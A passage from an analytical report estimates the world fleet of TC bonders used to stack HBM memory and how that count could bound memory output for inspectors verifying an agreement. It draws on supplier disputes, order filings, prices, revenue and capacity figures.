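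SK hynix kept Hanwha as a supplier but also placed a new order with Hanmi. By December 2025 SK hynix was not using Hanwha's bonders for HBM4, although it had bought them for HBM3E months earlier. In June 2026 it ordered another 44.2 billion won of machines from Hanmi, for delivery by early September. In October Hanmi announced that SK hynix had given it a plaque thanking it for supporting mass production.

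The dispute matters for verification because it showed how involved Hanmi stays with its machines after selling them. Hanmi had some 60 engineers at one customer, so it almost certainly knew each bonder's location, condition and upgrades. It probably also knew roughly how heavily the machines were used. It still has support offices in Icheon and Cheongju, where SK hynix has factories. Inspectors could compare Hanmi's service records with its sales ledger to check whether a bonder was still where Hanmi had delivered it.

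Patel and colleagues pointed out that SK hynix also depended on Hanmi's maintenance to keep shipping HBM. A state that hid bonders from inspectors would have to ask the maker for help maintaining them, which would leave a record, or learn to maintain them itself.

Hanmi lost its daily view of the Icheon machines when it withdrew its staff. A supplier can keep track of installed machines only while the business relationship lasts, and a customer that has once lost the supplier's engineers has good reason to train its own. Service records would therefore be most complete for friendly customers and could be missing for the machines that inspectors most wanted to check.

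### The patent case

Hanmi sued Hanwha before SK hynix placed its first order with the newcomer. It filed the suit in Seoul on 4 December 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Precision Machinery "Hanmi Semiconductor's False Patent Infringement Claims"*. Hanmi claims that Hanwha copied patented features of its bonder, including a layout with two modules and four heads. It alleges that two employees who had worked on the machine took the technology when they moved to Hanwha. Hanwha says it developed its bonder through its own research.

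In May 2025 Hanwha asked the patent authorities to cancel two of Hanmi's patents, and by October it had filed an infringement suit of its own. The suit concerns three patents on handling flux (권, 2026, *한미반도체 VS 한화세미텍, TC본더 특허분쟁 조정 돌입…재판 연기*). They cover a method for checking that the flux is evenly spread, the wavelength of light used for the check, and a device that levels the flux. Hanwha argues that Hanmi's white inspection light contains the blue wavelengths in Hanwha's patent. Hanmi replies that inspecting with white light is a different technology from using a specific blue wavelength.

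At Hanwha's request, the court postponed the fourth hearing in Hanwha's suit, scheduled for 3 November 2026, because both companies had agreed in October to try mediation. Each side was to have an hour at the hearing to present its technology. A mediated settlement would be as binding as one reached in court. If mediation fails, the suits and the challenge to Hanmi's patents can continue.

If Hanmi wins its legal battle with Hanwha, SK hynix could find it hard to keep buying from Hanwha. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor and Hanwha Semitek Legal Battle over 'TC Bonder'* reports that Hanwha pledged land and buildings worth about 80.3 billion won to SK hynix as security for its supply contracts, almost exactly the value of its orders at that point. Analysts linked the pledge to worries about the lawsuit.

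Inspectors would need sales records that list heads as well as machines, because Hanmi's disputed layout has four heads, while the bonders that SK hynix ordered from ASMPT in November 2025 have two each.

### What this means for a count

If the TechInsights shares are roughly right, inspectors could trace about 95% of recent HBM bonder revenue through the sales records of four companies, and most of the rest through those of Hanwha and Toray. The firms are in South Korea, Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands, so an agreement would need those governments' cooperation even if the main parties were the United States and China. Some of the information is already public. For example, Hanmi disclosed the value and delivery period of SK hynix's June 2026 order in a regulatory filing.

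Among the established makers, SEMES's sales are the hardest to verify. Inspectors can check Hanmi's records of sales to Micron against those of Micron, an independent buyer, but SEMES and Samsung belong to the same group, which could alter both sets of records to match. Outsiders also have trouble measuring SEMES's sales to Samsung. The TechInsights share implies that SEMES sold about 67 billion won of HBM bonders in the first three quarters of 2025, far less than its target of 250 billion won for 2024. SEMES may have missed its target, TechInsights may have undercounted sales within the group, or Samsung may have bought fewer machines in 2025, which TechInsights describes as a slower year for the market. Inspectors would probably have to visit SEMES's factory and count machines as they left.

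New makers are a more lasting problem. SK hynix went from one supplier to three in about half a year, and an inspector with an old list would have missed Hanwha's machines. Omitting a maker weakens an upper bound by more than that maker's market share, because a state evading the count would buy from it on purpose. Chinese firms are developing bonders too. But Hanwha took about five years from starting development to its first sale, despite decades of experience with similar machines and a willing customer nearby. If that is typical, inspectors who watched development programmes as well as sales would have some warning.

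Makers also keep adding models. Hanmi first showed its Wide TC Bonder, intended for HBM5 and HBM6, in Shanghai in March 2026, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Hanmi Semiconductor Unveils '2.5D TC Bonder' for the First Time* (2026). Hanmi had planned to launch the machine in the second half of 2026 but by October had moved the date to 2027, Chiang reports. Hanmi expects memory makers to use the machine while hybrid bonding is delayed. It does not expect them to need hybrid bonding until they mass-produce stacks of 16 or more dies around 2029.

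If Hanmi is right, TC bonders will build most HBM for several more years, and a count begun now would stay useful for that long. Samsung may switch sooner. The head of research at SEMES expects hybrid bonding tools to come into full use after HBM5 (권, 2026, *세메스 "HBM5 이후 하이브리드 본딩 툴 본격 사용"*). Samsung is already preparing a line of about 50 hybrid bonders for memory and logic chips (Wang, 2026, *Samsung weighs Besi's Korean rivals for 50-bonder hybrid bonding line*). Inspectors who counted only TC bonders would miss any HBM made on that line.

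## Estimating how many bonders exist from orders, prices and sales

The makers do not publish how many TC bonders they have delivered, so outsiders must estimate it. Public evidence suggests that 550 to 1,200 machines for stacking memory existed worldwide in late 2026, probably 700 to 1,000. The range is wide mainly because most of the evidence is in sums of money, and the price of a machine is uncertain.

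### Stock-exchange notices

The estimate that SK hynix ordered about 15 machines from Hanmi in June 2026 is based on the order's disclosed value, 44.2 billion won. Hong (2026), in *Hanmi Semiconductor wins 44.2 billion won HBM4 bonder order*, divides this by a typical price of about 3 billion won per machine and gets 14 or 15. The Korea Times (2026) converts the order's value to $28.7 million, or about $1.9 million per machine if there were 15.

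The same division works for earlier orders. The table adds up SK hynix's known orders with Hanmi since mid-2023. The figures come from Hwang (2024), *Hanmi Semiconductor wins $110 mn HBM equipment order from SK Hynix*, and from The Asia Business Daily, including *SK Hynix Places 9.7 Billion Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi Semiconductor*.

| Period | Orders, billion won | Machines at 3 billion won each |
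|---|---|---|
| July to December 2023 | 101.2 | 34 |
| January to June 2024 | 257.4 | 86 |
| 2025 | 55.2 | 18 |
| January to June 2026 | 53.9 | 18 |
| Total | 467.7 | 156 |

Some of this money did not buy machines. The total for 2025 includes a May order of 42.8 billion won, which Hong also puts at about 15 machines. But The Asia Business Daily says this sum included value-added tax, which is 10% in South Korea. Without the tax, the order was 38.9 billion won, or 13 machines. Another contract, in November 2025, was worth 1.567 billion won, about half the price of a bonder, so it probably covered parts or an upgrade.

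Some orders also never appear in notices. A company on South Korea's main stock exchange must disclose a supply contract if it is worth at least 5% of the previous year's sales. For Hanmi in 2026 the threshold is about 28.8 billion won, so a customer could order nine bonders at 3 billion won each without Hanmi having to disclose the order. ETNews's *한미반도체, 대만 파운드리 기업에 패키징 장비 대량 공급* (2026) describes a Taiwanese chip manufacturer's order for ten or more Hanmi bonders. The order was probably just below the threshold, and Hanmi disclosed neither the customer nor the value. Those bonders package processors, so they do not belong in a count of memory bonders, but an HBM maker's order could go unannounced in the same way.

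Hanmi announces some contracts that it is not required to disclose. In January 2026 it disclosed a 9.65 billion won bonder order from SK hynix, enough for about three machines. In October it disclosed an order for cutting machines worth 4.24% of its annual sales (권, 2026, *한미반도체, 삼성전기서 245억 장비 수주…첫 대형 발주*). Because Hanmi announces only some of its small contracts, an outsider can conclude little when no notice appears. The Korean rule does not apply to SEMES, which is unlisted, or to ASMPT and the Japanese makers, which are not listed in South Korea.

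### Reported unit counts

Korean trade papers sometimes report machine counts from unnamed industry sources. These counts cover suppliers that publish no notices, but they don't all measure the same thing. The table draws on TrendForce's *Rising HBM Production by Samsung and SK Hynix* (2024) for SEMES, Wang for Micron, TrendForce's *The TC Bonder Dispute* (2025) for Hanwha, and TrendForce's December 2025 report for the rest.

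| Buyer | Maker | Machines | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung | SEMES | Nearly 100 | Deliveries in the year to June 2024 |
| Micron | Hanmi | Dozens | Shipments in 2024 |
| Micron | Hanmi | About 50 | Order in early 2025 |
| Micron | Hanmi | 20 to 30 | Order expected in the second half of 2025 |
| SK hynix | Hanwha | 12 | Orders in March 2025 |
| SK hynix | ASMPT | 7 | Order in November 2025 |
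| SK hynix | ASMPT and others | About 50 | Machines in use for HBM4 in December 2025 |
| SK hynix | Not yet decided | About 100 | Order expected in March 2026 |

The 50 machines that SK hynix was using for HBM4 were only part of its fleet. By June 2024, it had placed orders with Hanmi worth enough to buy about 120 bonders at 3 billion won each. Most of the others were presumably building HBM3E, and SK hynix may be able to move some of them to HBM4. An inspector who took 50 as the company's total would set the bound far too low.

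Expected orders are less reliable than deliveries. SK hynix's known orders with Hanmi in the first half of 2026 come to about 18 machines, far short of 100. It may have bought the rest from ASMPT or Hanwha, whose orders are harder to see, or it may have delayed buying them. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Places 44.2bn Won TC Bonder Order with Hanmi* (2026) mentions concerns that limited investment could delay SK hynix's move to HBM4, which suggests that it delayed buying at least some of them.

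Some published counts are also less independent than they look. Several newspapers reported that the June 2026 order covered about 15 machines, but they all divided the same contract value by the same assumed price, so their agreement does not confirm the price or the number of machines.

### Unit prices

The usual figure of 3 billion won per bonder is for Hanmi's machines. Hanwha's 12 bonders cost SK hynix 42 billion won, or 3.5 billion won each. ASMPT's seven cost about 4 billion won each, although each has only two heads. At the exchange rates in these reports, 3 to 4 billion won is roughly $2 million to $2.7 million.

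SEMES's machines appear to be much cheaper. If its bonder sales rose from 100 billion won in 2023 to its target of 250 billion won in 2024, and were spread evenly within each year, it took in about 175 billion won in the year to June 2024. For 100 machines, that is 1.75 billion won each, or about $1.3 million. If sales had stayed at the 2023 level, the price would be 1 billion won. SEMES sells to its parent group, Samsung, so the price may also reflect how Samsung divides profits between its companies.

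Price changes also affect the count. If 3 billion won is the price after Hanmi's reported rise of 25–28% in April 2025, SK hynix previously paid about 2.4 billion won per machine. Orders placed before the rise account for nearly 80% of the money, so pricing them at the current rate would undercount the fleet. Applying the lower price to those orders raises the total in the first table from 156 machines to about 190.

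### Makers' revenue

Revenue figures can cover every maker, including those that publish no order notices. TechInsights put Hanmi's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $247.7 million and its market share at 71.2%, which imply a total market of about $348 million. At an assumed average price of $2 million, that is about 174 machines. The next table shows how the result changes with the price.

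| Assumed average price | Reason for choosing it | Machines in nine months |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | Average in one market report | 290 |
| $1.6 million | Price before a 25% rise to $2 million | 217 |
| $2 million | Roughly 3 billion won | 174 |
| $2.5 million | Price after a 25% rise from $2 million | 139 |
| $2.7 million | ASMPT's 4 billion won | 129 |

With a 28% price rise, the two middle alternatives become 223 and 136 machines. The actual effect was probably smaller, because Hanmi reportedly raised prices only for SK hynix, and much of its revenue that year came from Micron.

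Digital Today (2026) reports that Hanmi's revenue from all products was 576.7 billion won in 2025 but only 83 billion won in the fourth quarter, half the amount in the third. HBM bonders brought in nearly three-quarters of Hanmi's revenue over the first nine months. If that proportion and Hanmi's market share both held in the fourth quarter, the HBM bonder market for the whole year was about $407 million, or just over 200 machines at $2 million each.

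Revenue can include maintenance, spare parts and upgrades as well as new machines. If these made up 10% of the $348 million, the estimate would fall from 174 machines to about 157. A maker's total revenue is even less useful for counting bonders, because it also covers other products. Hanmi had sold more than 200 cutting machines in 2026 by early October, more than twice as many as the year before, according to 권. EMSNow's *HANMI Semiconductor Expands Presence in U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2026) lists other Hanmi products, including bonders for processors and shielding equipment for aerospace firms.

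Revenue figures can also leave machines out. 고 reports about $45 million more in Hanwha sales for 2025 than TechInsights' market shares allow. If TechInsights missed that amount, the market included about 20 more machines, and more still if SEMES's sales to Samsung were undercounted.

### Factory capacity

The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Stands Tall in the HBM Kingdom... 'Unsung Hero' Hanmi Semiconductor* (2024) reports that Hanmi could build 264 TC bonders a year and planned to raise that to 420 in 2025. An analyst quoted in the same newspaper's *Hanmi Semiconductor, Steady Orders for HBM TC Bonder* puts the same capacity at 22 machines a month, rising to about 35.

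Hanmi sold far fewer machines than it had the capacity to build. Its estimated bonder revenue for 2025, about $289 million, is equivalent to 145 machines at $2 million each, which is 55% of the old capacity and 35% of the planned capacity. In the first quarter of 2026, Hanmi's sales of all products came to only 50.9 billion won, equivalent to at most 17 bonders at 3 billion won each, compared with the 66 a quarter that the old capacity allowed.

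The plan for 420 machines seems to reflect what Hanmi hoped to sell. At 3 billion won each, they would bring in 1.26 trillion won, close to the 1.2 trillion won in total sales that Hanmi expected for 2025. Its actual sales were less than half of what it expected. Adding up yearly capacity would therefore greatly overstate the number of bonders.

Capacity is more useful as a limit on hidden sales. If Hanmi could build 264 machines in 2025 and sold 145, it could have built 119 more that do not appear in its reported revenue. Inspectors could check the factory's parts purchases and testing records to see whether it was partly idle. Hsiao reported in July 2026 that Hanmi was hurrying to expand output. The limit may therefore matter less in future, because a factory running near capacity has little room for secret production.

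### Customs data

Customs records should show bonders that cross a border, but they would miss a large share of all bonders. Hanmi, Hanwha and SEMES build their machines in South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung do most of their stacking, so most of the machines sold to those two customers never leave the country. The records also usually group TC bonders with other chip-assembly machines.

Export data should work better for Micron, which has no HBM factory in South Korea. TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor Reportedly Sees Strong TC Bonder Demand from Micron, Chinese Clients* (2025) reports that nearly 90% of Hanmi's sales in the first quarter of 2025 came from abroad, much of it from Micron. Hong's figures imply that Hanmi's total sales that quarter were about 148 billion won, so foreign customers paid about 133 billion. At 3 billion won each, that would pay for about 44 bonders if Hanmi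 sold nothing else abroad. That is close to the roughly 50 machines Micron reportedly ordered around that time, though some may have shipped later.

Customs records that give only the value of exports can mislead about the number of units shipped when prices change. SemiAnalysis' *ChipBook May '26 Edition* (2026) found that higher prices pushed the value of global memory exports to a record in April 2026, although the number of chips shipped was about the same as a year before. An increase in the value of bonder exports could likewise come from higher prices or a shift to more expensive models.

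Counting exports of used machines as new ones causes a different error. SK hynix plans to start supplying HBM from a plant in Indiana in 2027. If it moved bonders there from South Korea, customs would record exports even though the number of bonders worldwide had not grown.

### A market report that counts fewer machines

LP Information's *Global TC Bonder for HBM Market Growth 2026-2032* (2026) counts 152 bonders sold worldwide in 2024 at an average of $1.2 million, for a market of about $182 million. It puts the 2025 market at $178 million. TechInsights credits Hanmi alone with $247.7 million in the first nine months of 2025.

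The figure for 2024 also looks low compared with the known orders. Between January and June 2024, SK hynix ordered 257.4 billion won of bonders from Hanmi, about $188 million at the exchange rate of the time, which is more than LP Information's figure for the whole market that year. SEMES's nearly 100 machines in the year to June 2024 would be about two-thirds of the 152, though only part of that period fell in 2024.

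Differences in definition could explain some of the gap in the number of machines:

- LP Information may count only bonders dedicated to HBM, while SEMES's total may include machines for other products or for research.
- It may leave out SEMES's sales to Samsung because they take place within a group, although it does list SEMES among the main makers.
- It may count a machine when the customer accepts it. SK hynix's order of June 2024 was the largest of the series, at 149.9 billion won, and some of those machines may not have counted until 2025.
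- A double machine might count as one bonder or two.

These explanations work less well for the gap in sales value. Counting a double machine as one unit or two changes the number of units but not their total value. Late acceptance would move sales from 2024 into 2025, yet LP Information's estimate of the market is slightly smaller for 2025. Leaving out SEMES would not explain the gap either, since Hanmi's revenue alone exceeds LP Information's total. LP Information might exclude service, parts and optional equipment, but these would have to make up a large share of Hanmi's revenue to account for the difference. LP Information probably undercounted the market.

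A count by supplier gives a higher number for 2024. Hanmi's total sales in 2024 were about 559 billion won. If bonders made up three-quarters of that, as in 2025, Hanmi sold about 140 machines at 3 billion won each or 175 at 2.4 billion won. The orders fit this assumption fairly well, since SK hynix had ordered 358.7 billion won of Hanmi's bonders by June 2024 and Micron had ordered at least another 22.6 billion. SEMES adds about 50 machines if half of its reported deliveries fell in 2024, or about 140 if it met its sales target at a price of 1.75 billion won each. That puts the two companies' combined sales at 190 to 315 machines, not counting any from ASMPT, Shinkawa or Toray.

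### The world fleet in late 2026

The next table combines these estimates into a total for early December 2026. It assumes that HBM makers have not scrapped any bonders, because even machines too old for the newest stacks may still build 8-high ones.

| Period of sale | Low | High | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to the end of 2023 | 100 | 300 | Mostly a guess, based on SEMES's sales in 2023 and older Japanese machines |
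| 2024 | 190 | 350 | Hanmi and SEMES; the high figure adds 35 from other makers |
| 2025 | 160 | 275 | A $407 million market at $2.5 million or $1.6 million a machine; the high figure adds Hanwha's missing sales |
| January to early December 2026 | 110 | 240 | Hanmi's sales at 3 billion won a machine, scaled up to the whole market |
| Total | 560 | 1,165 | |

The first row has the least evidence. At 1.75 billion won each, SEMES's 100 billion won of sales in 2023 would represent about 57 machines. Shinkawa and Toray had previously supplied more of Samsung's bonders than SEMES did, but there is no public count of their machines. Hanmi probably added few machines before 2024, which its vice chairman called the first year its dual bonder would contribute significantly to sales.

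The estimate for 2026 starts from Hanmi's sales of 50.9 billion won in the first quarter and 181 billion in the third, plus a forecast of 227.6 billion for the second from the brokerage Sangsangin Securities. The low figure counts sales only through September and assumes that bonders made up half of them, because Hanmi's other products were growing quickly. The high figure adds about 120 billion won for October and November, and assumes that bonders made up three-quarters of sales and that Hanmi's market share had fallen to 60%.

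These 2026 figures already include SK hynix's January and June orders, so adding those 18 machines would count them twice. Other reports point to strong sales after the weak first quarter. Hanmi's chairman said that bonder orders were concentrated in the second quarter and would accelerate in the second half of the year. Hanwha's third-quarter revenue from chipmaking equipment more than doubled from a year earlier. If SK hynix did place the expected order for 100 machines, mostly with ASMPT and Hanwha, the 2026 total would be near the top of the range.

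As a rough check, counting the machines by buyer gives a total of about 410. SK hynix's known orders come to about 156 machines from Hanmi, 26 from Hanwha, and at least 31 from ASMPT if "dozens" means 24 or more. Micron has at least 74 from Hanmi on the same reading of "dozens". Samsung received nearly 100 from SEMES in the year to June 2024, and SEMES's revenue in the first nine months of 2025 would add 23 at $2 million each. The count leaves out most Japanese bonders, most sales in 2026 and any unreported orders, so the true total should be well above 410.

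The true number is unlikely to be at either end of the range, because all the low assumptions or all the high ones would have to be right at once. A total of 700 to 1,000 machines is more plausible. This includes bonders that established makers sold to Chinese firms, but not those Chinese companies built themselves.

An inspector setting an upper bound would still have to start from the high figure, and would need to know which country each machine was in. News reports said the June 2026 order was for SK hynix's Cheongju site, but notices and press reports often identify only the buyer. Micron, for example, has been preparing HBM plants in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and Singapore, so its order for about 50 machines could have gone to any of them.

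## Turning a number of bonders into a number of memory stacks

A world fleet of 700 to 1,000 bonders could correspond to very different amounts of memory, depending on how fast the machines run and how many of their stacks work. The conversion is a short multiplication:

good stacks per year = machines × placement rate × 8,760 hours × utilisation × stack yield ÷ bonds per stack

Setting utilisation and stack yield to 100% turns this into an upper bound. With realistic values, it estimates what a factory actually makes.

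### The terms and who could know them

| Term | Meaning | Who could know it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | Bonders that can build the stack in question | Inspectors, by counting |
| Placement rate | Dies one machine bonds in an hour of running | The owner and the machine's maker |
| Utilisation | Share of the year's hours in which the machine does productive work | The owner; the maker's service engineers, roughly |
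| Stack yield | Share of started stacks that work when finished | The owner |
| Bonds per stack | Number of DRAM dies, so 12 for a 12-high stack | Anyone with a sample |

A bonder's maker may know its placement rate nearly as well as its owner does. Kulicke & Soffa's slides, *TCB Process Options to Achieve the Lowest Cost*, describe a model that predicts the rate for a customer's process before the customer runs it. The company then compares the prediction with the machine's logs to find out why the machine is slower. Those logs would help an inspector because they probably also show when the machine was idle.

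TC bonder makers do not seem to publish utilisation figures. The nearest public figure is for ball bonders, older machines that connect chips with fine wire. Kulicke & Soffa's memory customers ran theirs at more than 85% in the last quarter of 2025, up from the mid-70s a year earlier, according to StatementDog's earnings-call transcript, *庫力索法 (KLIC) 2026 Q1 法說會逐字稿*. 80% is therefore a fair assumption for a TC bonder in a busy year, though it may be too high for a factory that often stops its machines to set them up for new products.

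Stack yield is the hardest term for an outsider to determine. *CATCH* (2025), a cost model for packages made of several dies, calculates it from the chance that each joint succeeds and the chance that the machine aligns each die correctly. If a die had 10,000 joints and one bad joint ruined the stack, a 99% success rate per die would require a failure rate of no more than about one joint in a million.

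Every layer of a stack has to work, so a yield of 99% per die gives a 12-high stack a yield of 0.99^12, or 88.6%. (Patel and colleagues give 87% for the same case, which appears to be an error.) At 95% per die, the stack yield falls to 54%. Patel and colleagues warn that this calculation is too simple, because small tilts that are harmless in a few layers can add up to a fault in a taller stack.

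They think HBM makers lose more to faults on the wafer than to faults in stacking. Dies that fail a test before stacking do not affect the formula, because they never reach the bonder. Faults that appear only in the finished stack, such as poor power delivery to the upper layers, do affect it, because the bonder has already spent time on every die in the stack.

### One machine for one year

Suppose a bonder places 1,000 dies an hour and runs 80% of the time. Over a year it places 1,000 × 8,760 × 0.8 dies, or about 7.0 million. At 12 bonds per stack, that is enough to start 584,000 stacks. If each bond succeeds 99% of the time, 88.6% of the stacks work, which leaves about 518,000.

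The next table repeats the calculation for other rates and for 8-high stacks. All the inputs are illustrative. The highest rate, 1,726 dies an hour, is the fastest demonstration of the complete film process that Kulicke & Soffa published. It dates from 2016, but no maker appears to have published a current figure.

| Dies per hour | Stack | Stacks started | Good stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8-high | 438,000 | 404,000 |
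| 500 | 12-high | 292,000 | 259,000 |
| 1,000 | 8-high | 876,000 | 808,000 |
| 1,000 | 12-high | 584,000 | 518,000 |
| 1,726 | 8-high | 1,512,000 | 1,395,000 |
| 1,726 | 12-high | 1,008,000 | 893,000 |

Today's machines could be even faster. In 2022, Hanmi's vice chairman claimed that the company's dual bonder was about four times as productive as competitors' machines, according to Asia Business Daily. One cannot convert that claim into dies per hour without knowing which competitors Hanmi meant and how fast their machines were.

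### Which inputs matter most

Starting from the case with 1,000 dies an hour and 518,000 good 12-high stacks, the following table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Good stacks a year | Multiple of the starting case |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of 500 an hour | 259,000 | 0.50 |
| Four heads instead of two, so 2,000 an hour | 1,035,000 | 2.00 |
| Tacking only, at 3,500 an hour | 1,812,000 | 3.50 |
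| 8-high stacks | 808,000 | 1.56 |
| 16-high stacks | 373,000 | 0.72 |
| 95% success per bond | 316,000 | 0.61 |
| 99.9% success per bond | 577,000 | 1.11 |
| 60% utilisation | 388,000 | 0.75 |
| 95% utilisation | 615,000 | 1.19 |

The placement rate has by far the largest effect on output, which changes sevenfold between the slowest and fastest rates in the table. Stack height and yield each change output by about a factor of two, and utilisation changes it by less. The placement rate depends mainly on the bonding route and the number of heads.

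Inspectors would therefore want a separate conversion factor for each HBM maker. Patel and colleagues call SK hynix's oven process "far more productive" than the film process, but they are comparing whole processes. Because SK hynix's bonders also heat and press every die in a 12-high stack, they may be only moderately faster than Samsung's. No one has published a measurement of the difference.

Stack height matters much less if the agreement limits gigabytes instead of stacks. With dies of 24 gigabits each, an 8-high stack holds 24 gigabytes, a 12-high stack 36 and a 16-high stack 48. The machine in the example would make 19.4 million gigabytes a year as 8-high stacks, 18.6 million as 12-high and 17.9 million as 16-high. The small differences come only from yield. A limit in gigabytes has its own weakness, because the HBM4 standard also allows 32-gigabit dies, and a factory that switched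 to them would get a third more memory from the same number of placements.

### A check against world output

Hyundai Motor Securities (2026), in *타오르는 시장에 솟구치는 투자*, forecast in May that HBM makers would ship 36 billion gigabits in 2026, 63.6% more than in 2025. It expected 68% of this to be HBM3E and the rest HBM4. Both use 24-gigabit dies, so the forecast amounts to 1.5 billion dies, or 125 million stacks if all were 12-high.

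At 518,000 stacks per machine, 241 bonders could have built all of that. The estimated world fleet is three to four times as large. The next table shows what each machine would have had to do for different fleet sizes, with utilisation held at 80% and success per bond at 99%. The smallest fleet includes only the machines that can be matched to a buyer using reported orders, deliveries and revenue.

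| Fleet | Good 12-high stacks per machine | Dies per hour while running |
|---|---|---|
| 410 | 305,000 | 590 |
| 700 | 179,000 | 345 |
| 1,000 | 125,000 | 240 |
| 1,165 | 107,000 | 205 |

Even with the smallest fleet, the average rate per machine is well below 1,000 dies an hour. With 700 to 1,000 machines, it is below the range of 500 to 1,000 dies an hour that Patel gave for advanced TC bonders in 2022.

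Less favourable inputs could explain this. At 500 dies an hour, 60% utilisation and 95% success per bond, the formula gives 118,000 stacks per machine, slightly below the per-machine result for a fleet of 1,000. Reducing the rate to 250 dies an hour and keeping the other inputs at their original values gives a similar figure, 129,000, so we cannot tell from world totals whether slow machines, idle machines or bad stacks are responsible.

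The fleet estimate could also be too high, because it relies on uncertain prices and assumes no machines have been scrapped. Machines that arrived during 2026 worked for only part of the year, and allowing for this would raise output per machine by about a tenth. On the other hand, ASMPT says customers have more than 500 of its TC bonding systems in mass production worldwide, for all uses. If more of those systems stack memory than reported orders suggest, the fleet is larger than estimated and each machine makes even less.

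The output figure is uncertain too. Hyundai Motor Securities put demand for HBM in 2026 at 28.5 billion gigabits, about a fifth below its forecast for shipments. If output matched demand, it was 99 million stacks, and the gap is wider.

For a rough estimate of a factory's output, 125,000 to 180,000 stacks per machine per year is probably a better starting point than any published demonstration, because it reflects how the industry uses its bonders in practice. It is still a ratio of two estimates and an average over companies with different processes. A factory that builds only one mature product could easily exceed this range.

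### How loose the upper bound becomes

An upper bound cannot use that average. It has to assume the fastest plausible rate, no idle time and no bad stacks.

The Kulicke & Soffa slides give a "sprint" rate of 3,500 dies an hour for a two-head machine planned for the end of 2016. This is presumably its speed when the bonding itself takes very little time. The machine bonds dies to package substrates, not to wafers as in HBM production, but the rate matches the 3,500 an hour projected for tacking dies onto a stack. At that rate a machine could place 30.7 million dies a year, enough for 2.6 million 12-high stacks. That is 14 to 20 times what the average machine in a fleet of 700 to 1,000 seems to make.

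Suppose a state needs 56 to 80 bonders to make 10 million stacks a year. The upper bound on those bonders' output would be 143 million to 204 million stacks a year, more than the world was expected to produce in 2026. With four-head machines placing 7,000 dies an hour, the bound would double. A bound this loose could show that a state with one or two bonders is not a large producer, but not that an established producer was keeping to a quota.

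Inspectors could tighten the bound if they were sure that a factory had no presses or lasers to finish tacked stacks. They could then rule out tacking and use the rate for complete bonding. At 1,726 dies an hour, the bound falls to about 1.3 million stacks per machine, or 7 to 10 times average output. But that rate comes from an old demonstration, and a modern machine may be faster.

Timing the machines at work would be less reliable, since an owner who knew inspectors were measuring could run them slowly. Slower heating or a longer pause before release would look like a normal process choice. Inspectors would do better to test each model at the maker's premises with their own dies, or to read logs from before the inspection that the owner could not have altered. Either method would show the fastest rate only for the processes tested or logged, so inspectors would still have to add a margin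 for the next improvement. That margin would have to be large, since a single process change at Kulicke & Soffa raised output by 40%.

### Whether bonding is the limiting step

The formula gives the number of stacks that a set of bonders could build with a steady supply of dies. A factory also needs memory wafers with through-silicon vias (TSVs), base dies, moulding or film equipment, and testers. Its output is limited by whichever of these, including the bonders, can support the fewest stacks, so a count of bonders predicts output well only where bonders are the limit.

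The industry measures HBM capacity in wafers with TSVs per month, because TSV equipment is the main bottleneck in converting DRAM lines to HBM. Hyundai Motor Securities gives the combined TSV capacity of Samsung, SK hynix and Micron as follows.

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 265,000 |
| 2025 | 355,000 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 470,000 |
| 2027 (possible) | 650,000 |

The average for 2026 is about 412,000 wafers a month, or 4.95 million over the year. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for roughly 450 dies the size of those in SK hynix's HBM4 stack, so those wafers would carry about 2.2 billion dies. The forecast shipments contain 1.5 billion dies, about two-thirds of that. Bad dies, bad stacks and the time needed to turn a wafer into a finished stack could plausibly account for the other third.

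At 1,000 dies an hour and 80% utilisation, about 315 bonders could stack all 2.2 billion dies. At 500 an hour, it would take 630. The industry seems to have more than 630, so it may have more bonding capacity than wafers to feed it. In that case, the low output per machine in the world check is partly due to bonders sitting idle for lack of dies, and buying another bonder would not produce more memory. But if the true rate is nearer 250 an hour, bonding could be the limiting step. Without a measured rate, the public figures fit both possibilities.

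Memory makers have a strong financial reason to buy more bonders than they need, because a bonder costs little compared with the memory it helps make, and a shortage would hold up production. Hyundai Motor Securities valued the HBM shipments it forecast for 2026 at $60.4 billion. A fleet of 700 to 1,000 bonders at $2 million each would cost $1.4 billion to $2 billion, around 3% of that year's sales. Those sales come to between $60 million and $86 million per bonder, so a bonder costs about as much as the memory it helps make in 8 to 12 days.

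Bonders were also a small part of Micron's spending. TrendForce cites a report that Micron was putting most of its $14 billion capital budget for 2025 into HBM production, packaging, research and testing. At $2 million each, the 50 or so bonders it ordered from Hanmi early that year would cost about $100 million, less than 1% of the budget. Micron could have bought twice as many without much effect on its plans.

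Cheap spares make a bonder count a less reliable guide to output in two ways. An honest company can look suspicious because it owns many more bonders than it needs. A state that wants to break an agreement can also buy extra machines early, declare them as spares, and use them when it has more wafers. Bonders are more likely to limit output where a state has trouble buying or maintaining them. SK hynix came close to that position in 2025, when Hanmi withdrew its engineers.

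TSV capacity gives a much tighter ceiling than bonders do. At the 2026 year-end rate, the three makers' lines could process about 2.5 billion dies a year, only 1.7 times the number in the forecast shipments. But this ceiling is less firm than it looks, because the wafer figures are analysts' estimates of the lines' normal throughput rather than their maximum, and an inspector could not confirm them by counting one type of machine. If inspectors could establish firm limits for both steps, they could use the lower one.

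Neither TSV capacity nor the number of bonders converts into memory at a constant rate. Average TSV capacity and the estimated number of bonders each rose by about a third between 2025 and 2026, while HBM shipments, measured in gigabits, were due to rise by almost two-thirds. Output per wafer and per bonder would therefore have risen by more than a fifth in one year. Better yields and fuller use of the lines could explain the increase, but an inspector who used the 2025 ratio would have substantially underestimated output in 2026.

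Timing can distort an estimate even more for a producer that is growing quickly. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates Huawei's output of AI chips from wafers and yields, without using bonders. It treats forecasts of annual wafer capacity as the level reached at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. Together, these adjustments cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese-made HBM to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. Bonding comes near the end of that process, so the delay after it is shorter, but a bonder installed in December still adds almost nothing to that year's production. Inspectors would need each bonder's installation date as well as the total number of bonders.

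### Machines that a factory cannot use

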